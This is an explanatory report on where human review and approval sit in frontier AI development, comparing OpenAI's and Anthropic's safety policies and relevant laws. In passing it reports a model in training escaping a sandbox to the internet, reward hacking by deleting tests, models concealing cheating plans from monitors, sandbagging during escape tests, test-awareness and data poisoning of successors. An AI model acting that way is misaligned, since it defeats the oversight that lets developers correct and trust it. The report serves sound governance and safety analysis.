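# Human oversight points in AI model development and release

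## What is a human oversight point in AI development?

A human oversight point is a step in developing or releasing an AI model at which a person is supposed to review, approve or verify something, either before work continues or while it goes on. For example, a researcher might read a sample of the training data, or an executive might look at test results before agreeing to a release. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make public claims about how safe their models are, and many of those claims depend on such checks having taken place. An oversight point may be written into a policy or may only be something people expect, and it exists even if nobody does the check.

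To find such steps one has to know roughly how a company makes a model, and who passes what to whom.

### From training data to public release

Companies divide the process differently. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI, divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The account of OpenAI's work in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* divides it into pre-training, post-training, product development and policy. Both divisions are too coarse to show where work passes from one person or team to another, so this report follows one large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, through eight smaller stages. Their order is approximate because teams test and change a model many times before release.

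AI development starts with data collection. Staff gather text, code and images from the web, licensed sources and contractors who write examples, and filter out duplicates and material they do not want the model to learn from. The resulting dataset goes to the pre-training team.

In pre-training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text. The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The team hands the final checkpoint to the people who run post-training, which refines the raw model for particular kinds of work. Developers increasingly look to post-training for gains, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

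Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a broken program, and a grader, often a program or another model, scores each attempt. The software then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process produces more checkpoints, which go to the evaluation team, and many transcripts of the model's attempts.

Evaluation means testing a checkpoint's capabilities, including dangerous ones, and its behavior. It produces scores and a written report for whoever decides on safeguards and release. Evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after deployment, rather than at a single stage, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' published rules.

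Engineers then build safeguards around the model. They train it to refuse certain requests, add filters that block harmful output, and restrict who can use which features. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining such measures across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. The protected model and the test results for its safeguards then go to the teams that run the service.

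Internal deployment means using the model inside the company, often before any public release. Employees get a working tool, and the security and safety teams get logs of what it did. The model's access can be wide. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, describes staff connecting a model to the broader internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model that writes code at this stage may also help build its successor.

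At public release, customers get access through an app or a programming interface, and the company usually publishes test results that outside researchers and regulators can read. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, a survey of research on accountability for language-model applications, that providers change weights, safety layers and standing instructions after release. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later, and users who receive the new version may not know it has changed.

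### Handoffs, sign-offs and gates

A handoff occurs whenever one person, team or system passes work or information to the next. A handoff can involve many kinds of material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what it would open to outside assessors: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. At a handoff, one team can easily assume that another has done the checking. For example, the evaluators may assume that the checkpoint they tested is the one that will ship, while the release team assumes that the evaluators' tests worked.

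A sign-off is a named person's or body's recorded approval for work to pass to the next stage. A gate is an oversight point that blocks the next stage until approval is given. The two often coincide, but a company can have a sign-off without a gate. This happens, for example, when a safety lead signs a release form but the deployment software would run without the form.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This requirement would be a human oversight point only if someone had to read the documentation and could refuse to let the run continue. Otherwise, the run could continue as soon as the documentation existed.

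A human oversight point can be advisory or blocking. An advisory check yields an opinion that someone else may set aside. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A blocking check holds up the work by itself. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the reviewer is unsure, because the work continues under an advisory check and stops under a blocking one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a blocking rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

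Blocking doesn't require a person either. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's proposed training measures include an alert that pages someone on call and automatically pauses the run. Because the pause is automatic, the oversight point is whatever the person does next.

### Reviewing, approving, verifying and monitoring

People use these four words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about oversight comes from treating them as one.

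Reviewing means examining something and forming a judgment about it. For example, a researcher might read a sample of reinforcement-learning tasks and judge whether the model could score well on each by cheating. OpenAI's proposals include similar work. The Indian Express reports that agents would clean up training datasets alongside manual review.

Approving means deciding that work may go ahead. An executive who approves a release may rely entirely on other people's reviews. That is often reasonable, since nobody can read everything. It becomes rubber-stamping when the approver forms no judgment of their own, even about whether the reviews were good.

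Verifying is narrower, because it means checking one particular claim against independent evidence. An engineer might compare the digital fingerprint of the checkpoint about to ship with that of the checkpoint the evaluators tested. If the two match, the engineer has verified the claim "we tested this model," but hasn't learned whether the tests were good.

Monitoring means watching activity while it continues. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026 in which a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and reached the live internet. The AI monitor (an automated system that reads the activity of AI agents and flags what may be harmful) raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human responder started reviewing it three minutes later. Software therefore did the monitoring,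 and a person reviewed what it flagged. Monitoring cannot come before the activity it watches, so the model had already reached the internet by the time anybody looked.

### Four questions about any review

Suppose a company states that people reviewed some step. There are four things to ask.

1. Is the review specified? Somebody should have written down who checks what, when, and against which standard.
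2. Was it performed, on this model and this occasion?
3. Did the reviewer have the evidence and the authority to judge?
4. Would it have caught the fault, if there was one?

A review can take place at the start of development. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 peer-reviewed studies and found that writers repeatedly refer to a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. Company documents can be similarly vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Taken alone, that wording permits an assessment at any stage but does not require one.

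A review can be specified in a policy and performed as required, yet still be worth very little. In an invented example, a company's policy requires the head of evaluation to review the results of a hacking test before staff start using a new model. She reads all six pages of the report and signs it, and the system logs her visit. But the report contains only average scores. In a third of the test runs, the virtual machine crashed before the model could type a command, and the scoring script recorded each crash as a failure by the model, which made the model look harmless. Neither she nor a more diligent reviewer could tell from the averages whether the model was weak or the test was broken, and she never received the transcripts that would have shown the crashes. She also could not have blocked the model by refusing to sign, because a vice-president had the final say.

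With the transcripts and a veto, she would have the evidence and authority she lacks. Whether she would then notice the crashes depends on how many transcripts there are, how long she has to read them, and whether a crashed machine looks different in the transcript from a model that gave up.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction in a formal framework for safety-critical engineering. For work that needs human adjudication, the framework guarantees that no AI output is released as the finished product without an authorised person's recorded acceptance. It does not guarantee that the person's judgement is correct: "Human authority does not imply human correctness".

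*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recounts a case in which a legal filing cited decisions that did not exist. The lawyer who filed it missed the error, and so did the trial court, which relied on the citations in an order that an appeal court later vacated. The judge had ample authority and could have looked the decisions up. Cases like this show that qualified reviewers miss things, but not how often, because the cases come to light only when somebody eventually catches the error.

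Rare faults are especially hard for reviewers to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, which found invented content in 1.47% of cases. If such faults occur at random, a doctor who checks fifty cases has a roughly even chance of encountering none, and may then read the next fifty a little faster.

### Ceremonial and substantive review

Research on accountability distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, which Chaturvedi and colleagues define as actively questioning the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning behind an output. They report repeated warnings in the literature that ceremonial review tends to replace substantive review when reviewers have too much to read, or when the output is fluent enough to seem right. To resist this, reviewers need the underlying evidence, some indication of how uncertain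 the output is, its sources, and clear criteria. Committees can have the same problem, since one can meet regularly with no record of ever having changed a deployment decision.

The distinction is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Most studies of oversight in the survey relied on simulated conditions, and researchers have rarely measured how often reviewers in real deployments overrule a system. The survey covers people who check a model's output before using it, such as a clinician with a patient summary, but not agents, whose actions may be complete before anyone could review them. Applying its conclusions inside an AI company requires some extrapolation.

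In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) counted substantive and hollow review comments on 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files in 2,246 open-source projects. Instruction files are plain-language documents that tell coding agents how to behave in a software project. No compiler or test suite can determine whether such an instruction is wise, so review is the only check. They classed a comment as substantive if it raised at least one concern about the instruction file, and as hollow if it touched on the file without evaluating it.

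In 721 cases, nobody but the author left an effective comment. In another 949, reviewers commented on other parts of the same proposal but not on the instruction file. A log would show all 949 as reviewed, which is a problem for anyone who relies on records. In the remaining 1,200, the file itself drew some comment, and in 792 cases (27.6% of all 2,870) it drew a substantive one. Among human comments on the files, 18.9% were bare approvals such as "looks good to me".

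These were open-source projects, where reviewers are often volunteers, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI companies. Yang and colleagues included a change only if someone other than its author had commented on it, which leaves out the most neglected changes and so understates hollow review. The measure also overstates it, because a reviewer who read every line carefully, found nothing wrong and typed "looks good to me" is counted the same as one who never opened the file. Telling the two apart would require knowing beforehand whether the file had anything wrong with it.

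## Which decisions do company policies and laws reserve for people?

Large developers publish frontier safety policies, which set rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to train, use or release a model. It is easier to find out from these policies whether anyone was supposed to review a step than to tell from a log whether somebody really did. A policy doesn't prove that a review took place, but if it assigns a decision to nobody, a safety claim that depends on that decision relies on customary practice rather than a written rule.

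OpenAI sets out its rules in several documents. The Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and it names the people who decide. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. The November 2026 post adds rules for moving a model from one stage to the next. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

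Anthropic keeps its rules in one place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

### How each company reaches a decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a "High" threshold, meaning that it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, or a "Critical" threshold, meaning that it opens a new kind of route to severe harm. The group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts, if the automated results are not enough.

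A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. It sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the go/no-go decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

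The advisory group has little power of its own. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can renew those terms. Under the framework, the group has no ability to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without waiting for its advice.

Anthropic's central document is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Internal experts assess the risks and write the draft, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and make the resulting decisions about development and deployment. Afterward, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

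### Decisions from the start of training to changes after release

The table is ordered by stage of development. "Unspecified" means the policy doesn't assign the task to anyone in particular, although someone at the company may well do it. "Officer" means Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and "advisory group" means OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

| Decision | Company | Prepares the evidence | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule | Does work wait? |
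|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data and starting training | OpenAI | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | No general rule |
| | Anthropic | Internal experts, through Risk Reports | Unspecified | Officer, for "relevant" development decisions | Unspecified | Only in two scenarios involving competitors |
| Continuing reinforcement learning after a serious alert | OpenAI | AI monitors and automated investigators | Unspecified | Safety, security and research teams | Unspecified | Yes, if the teams cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes |
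| Judging dangerous capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI | Staff | Advisory group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Release waits at High; development also stops at Critical until standards exist |
| | Anthropic | Internal experts | Staff give feedback | Chief executive and officer | Unspecified | No general rule |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI | Unspecified, except for major new agents | Advisory group for major new agents; otherwise it "may" review | Chief executive or designee for major new agents; otherwise unspecified | Board | Yes, for a safety review |
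| | Anthropic | Internal experts | Unspecified | Officer, for "relevant" decisions | Unspecified | No; published analysis can come afterwards |
| Public release | OpenAI | Staff | Advisory group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Yes, until a High model has sufficient safeguards |
| | Anthropic | Internal experts | Staff give feedback on Risk Reports | Chief executive and officer; also board and Trust if the case leans on competitors' risks | Unspecified | No general rule |
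| Changing a released model | OpenAI | Staff | Advisory group, which also settles doubtful cases | Chief executive or designee | Board | Yes, if the framework covers the change and the model is at High |
| | Anthropic | Internal experts | Unspecified | Officer, for "relevant" decisions | Unspecified | No general rule |

It is clearest who must approve a decision at public release, and least clear at the start of development. OpenAI's two frameworks don't require a named person to approve a dataset or the start of a pre-training run. OpenAI can bring an earlier checkpoint under the Preparedness Framework if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, but somebody has to make that forecast and choose the checkpoint. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, so copying a finished model may require more approvals than starting to train one.

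Anthropic's officer has a broader duty that covers "relevant model development or deployment decisions". That could include starting a training run, depending on what "relevant" means. The officer also makes the judgment calls about what the policy means.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve important decisions for people, but they let automated systems produce or review some of the evidence. OpenAI's standard tests are automated, and human experts contribute when the advisory group wants more evidence. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the reports, but the company plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for problems. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems that could replace its whole research staff might also do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be capable of manipulating it. A chief executive who signed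 a report at that stage would be relying on evidence that few people had examined.

### Rules that make work wait

OpenAI's strongest blocking rule applies to Critical models. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, designates a model as Critical for the first time, because of the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

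The rule blocks work, but the company subject to it also sets the standard for resuming. Help Net Security reported that in mid-August, while Astra's status was still uncertain, some of its training and evaluations already met OpenAI's new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. The stop therefore applied to particular computing environments rather than to Astra as a whole. That may have been sensible, since a workload is less dangerous in a well-isolated environment than in a poorly isolated one. But it is much narrower than "halt further development", and deciding which workloads are safe enough to resume is itself an oversight point.

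During reinforcement learning, teams much lower in the company make the decision when they receive a serious alert. Help Net Security reports that the 30-minute rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as one OpenAI calls Sol. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. That speed is useful only if the person on duty feels entitled to use the control. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

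Under Anthropic's policy, work has to wait much less often. For internal deployment, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. If employees begin using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes the determination on 20 March, the analysis is due on 19 April, seven weeks after employees started using the model. The next Risk Report has to discuss how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The officer may have approved the model in February after careful study, but the policy sets no minimum for what that study must contain.

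### Where the wording leaves room

Anyone who wants to check compliance has to separate requirements from permissions, because nobody can breach a permission.

According to its November post, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment, or from internal to external deployment. The company adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so the required review need not involve the group. The Preparedness Framework, however, makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. The two policies are consistent if "may" refers to the many smaller steps outside that scope. In that case, either a senior committee or one engineer filling out a form could conduct the safety review for an ordinary internal deployment.

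The Frontier Governance Framework is similarly vague in places. If the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the framework doesn't specify who approves it. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. Such a document could be very useful to a reviewer because it states in advance what would make the decision wrong. The recommendations behind it come from the advisory group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

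Anthropic's policy leaves room for discretion mostly through imprecise wording. A new model needs its own published analysis if it is "significantly more capable". The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if comparisons with other developers play "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. If they don't, the chief executive and the officer approve the report alone. These criteria are reasonable, and a numerical definition of "major" would probably make little sense. But the officer makes the judgment calls on interpretation, so the two executives have a large say in whether they need anyone else's consent.

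Employees can object to these decisions but can't overrule them. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its employees and accepts anonymous reports of non-compliance, with quarterly updates to the board. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material.

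### When a model changes after evaluation

Because developers go on changing models after a review, each policy needs a rule for when an old approval has run out.

OpenAI's general test is whether a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Its examples include releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and adding significant features, if the change means existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Incremental updates count if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Smaller or fine-tuned versions of a model that did not reach the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless somebody has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

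A team may need to run a test to learn that the framework covers an update, but have no obvious reason to run it. In a hypothetical case, a team gives a released model two more weeks of reinforcement learning on debugging tasks, which unintentionally also makes it much better at finding security flaws. The update now falls under the framework, but only a hacking test would reveal that, and the team thinks it is just shipping a better debugger. The advisory group settles ambiguous cases, but only if someone notices the ambiguity and raises it with the group.

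The Frontier Governance Framework partly addresses this by having OpenAI decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that further training, new integrations or a serious incident has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. It can skip an update if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company with frequent releases could use that last exception often. The lighter tests that would catch the accidental hacker in the example are optional. OpenAI "may from time to time" run them between full assessments, for instance when it releases an updated model.

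Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a more mechanical trigger. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic progress, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The current policy relies instead on the three-to-six-month cycle of Risk Reports and on the judgment that a model is significantly more capable or more risky. For changes to safeguards, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with its last Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next one.

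Mechanical triggers also have drawbacks. In the same October 2024 update, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams to evaluate often at the expense of thoroughness. When a trigger fires too often, people rush the reviews just to complete them. It would probably be better to run a light automatic test on every changed checkpoint and call in a person when the result changes. OpenAI's optional lighter tests could serve this purpose if the company made them compulsory.

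### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Older versions used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded packages of safeguards such as ASL-2 and ASL-3. Under one earlier version, Anthropic had to establish either that a new model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate, or that the model had crossed a threshold and the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and repeated the capability assessment. This requirement was based on a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

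Before the rewrite, approvers asked whether a model met the standard for its capabilities. Now they approve a report that explains whether, and why, the benefits of training or deploying the company's models justify the risks. The new question is broader and in some ways more honest, since no threshold captures everything that matters. But it is also much harder to answer "no" to, because a company whose purpose is to build AI can always list benefits.

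Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others don't, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to plan for. The policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

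Thresholds are also of little use once deciding whether a model has crossed them becomes a matter of opinion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay is conditional. The company will hold back development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model capable of automating AI research and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will also hold back until its protections match its competitors' if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard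 that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to keep up but not necessarily a delay.

These conditions may rarely hold, and Anthropic itself expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether they do. The work then continues, because uncertainty about competitors means that the condition for delay has not been met. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic, like any company, remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

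One argument for the rewrite is that a promise to stop only works if the company is willing to keep it when stopping hurts its business, and Anthropic could always have amended the older policy at that point. Saying beforehand that it would probably not stop alone gives outsiders a more accurate picture. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, points out that the new reports let the company signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. That information is useful to a government, but it doesn't prevent the company from going ahead with the model.

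The revised policy requires the board and the Trust, as well as the chief executive and the officer, to explicitly approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to a risk that other developers already impose. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's procedure is stronger on this point because OpenAI's ordinary decision-makers apply these conditions without extra approval.

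In April 2026, a later version of Anthropic's policy gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to fully unredacted reports and instead guaranteed it to at least 200 employees, so that it could share the most sensitive details with fewer people.

That makes five versions between late February and early July. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the leadership decides on them. Checking whether a company followed its policy on a certain date requires first establishing which version was in force.

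### What the laws add

Most of the rules in the table are voluntary. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework and handles laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) likewise describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as an account of how its practices align with legal requirements.

SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and which governance practices ensure that it follows its own procedures. The law lets the company choose who makes these decisions. Its force comes from the duty to comply with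 the published framework, which gives companies a reason to word it cautiously. For example, a company whose framework said that an advisory group reviews every internal deployment would be in breach if it skipped one review, whereas a company whose framework said only that the group may review them could skip every review without a breach.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act, covers a company's internal arrangements in more detail. It asks signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, from the board down to operational teams. OpenAI has responded by making OpenAI OpCo LLC legally responsible for compliance with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited legally responsible for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's board exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes,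 but OpenAI's framework doesn't explain how that board would hold back a release that the chief executive in California had approved. The framework also doesn't name New York's RAISE Act, which builds on California's law.

The legal documents also cover some risks that the voluntary ones leave out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and adds harmful manipulation as a risk category. A model that might contribute to a disaster with 200 deaths could therefore fall under the legal framework without meeting the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. For such a model, OpenAI promises an assessment and a documented justification, and it refuses deployment if the risk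 is unacceptable. The Frontier Governance Framework does not name the people who decide. The Preparedness Framework does, but OpenAI wrote its procedure for much larger disasters.

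## Which everyday checks do training and evaluation depend on, and who does them now?

When executives approve a release, they mostly rely on reports that other people, and increasingly AI systems, have prepared. Those reports are accurate only if someone has properly done many smaller checks, such as inspecting the dataset, trying to cheat the grader, confirming that the test machine could not reach the internet, and reading some of the transcripts. Company policies seldom assign these checks to anyone.

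OpenAI lists many of these checks in the guidelines for reinforcement learning it published on 29 September 2026. Before a frontier run, it wants a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several senior people would review it, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case, and for any incident, in their performance reviews. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

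Software now does some of these checks. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room gives every research job an identifier. The software that runs a model needs the Control Room's permission before the model can produce output. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification.

The people with a veto see the argument but not the thousands of tasks, transcripts and code changes behind it, so someone else has to look at those.

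### Training data

People inspect training data by reading samples and searching the rest. If nobody does this, test answers may end up in the data, and the model's scores will then partly measure memorization. Somebody could also plant examples that teach the model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The model would look normal in every test that lacked the trigger.

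People can't read a whole dataset, and random samples reliably catch only common faults. If one document in 10,000 is harmful, someone who reads 300 at random has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one. Software therefore has to do most of the searching. The manual review that OpenAI proposes would make sense as a check on the filtering software, with people reading some of what it removed and some of what it kept.

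AI agents already generate and filter pre-training data, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper cites the system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing and safety, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It uses "handoff" to mean giving AI systems work, review or decisions that people used to handle. One risk it describes is that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could poison the data that trains its successor.

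OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers keep records of everywhere they use a model to generate data or grade work, according to IT之家. If the model later turns out to be misaligned, developers could use these records to find and remove its effects, but somebody would have to discover the misalignment first.

### Tasks and graders

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit mistakes in the grader. Suppose the model has to repair a program, and the grader gives full marks if all the program's tests pass. If the model finds that it can delete the failing tests, training reinforces that behaviour, which developers call reward hacking. A person who read a few of the highest-scoring attempts would probably notice, but someone who looked only at the rising average score would think training was going well.

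Checking a task properly involves solving it, trying to get the marks without solving it, and then reading what the model did. OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding such hacks and to adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was improving its reward models, which score other models' attempts, to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across tasks. When one AI system grades another in this way, a person has to judge whether the grader is any good.

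Under the guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting, but this rule is easy to break by accident. If a grader penalizes attempts in which the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan. Monitors would then lose some of their best evidence. OpenAI explains in its November post that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. A setting in the training code presumably controls whether a grader can see the reasoning. If nobody checks it, the run can finish with good scores but produce a model that is harder to monitor.

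### Evaluation settings and network access

If a test environment is too open, the model can affect things outside the test. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It restricts their privileges inside sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted code), runs the sandboxes inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the network. These measures all depend on correct configuration, and a misconfigured network service let a model out in September.

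AI systems do much of the checking of these barriers. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape the security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The guidelines also recommend attacking every service a model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. Delegating this work seems reasonable, since an escape is usually easy to verify once a model has found one. If the models find no escape, the result is harder to interpret, because either the sandbox is secure or the models deliberately held back.

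A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, in which case its score is poor evidence of how it behaves at work. OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds that block progress when it happens too much. Tracking and thresholds only work if somebody sets the threshold before seeing the results and checks how the software counts cases of recognition. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

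### Evaluation transcripts

A transcript records what a model read, wrote and did during a test. Reading transcripts lets people find faults that don't show up in scores, such as the crashed virtual machines in the hacking test described earlier. Transcripts may also show that a model with a low score wasn't trying.

AI agents now do much of this reading. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents create test data and environments, then summarise, filter and analyse the results. They cite the system cards for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, among other sources. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card acknowledges that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on a model's help with tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations. A summary can reveal a pattern across 10,000 runs, but someone who reads only the summary can't notice what it left out. The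 model that wrote it may also be closely related to the model under test.

OpenAI also recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can edit them. The guidelines present this mainly as an aid to investigating incidents. Write-once storage preserves the transcripts but doesn't ensure that anyone reads them routinely.

### Merged code

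People or systems review proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before the changes are merged into the shared codebase. In an AI company, that code includes the training software, the scoring scripts and the monitors. One faulty line in a scoring script can alter every result that depends on it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By November the share was above 90%, according to an Anthropic announcement that Pistillo and colleagues quote. Neither figure shows how much of the code people reviewed, because human review can be careful or absent whoever wrote the code.

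The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. They are a better measure of the work of review, though, because reviewers have to read them. If the company still wanted a person to read every change, an engineer who spent an hour a day on reviews in 2024 would now need eight hours at the same speed.

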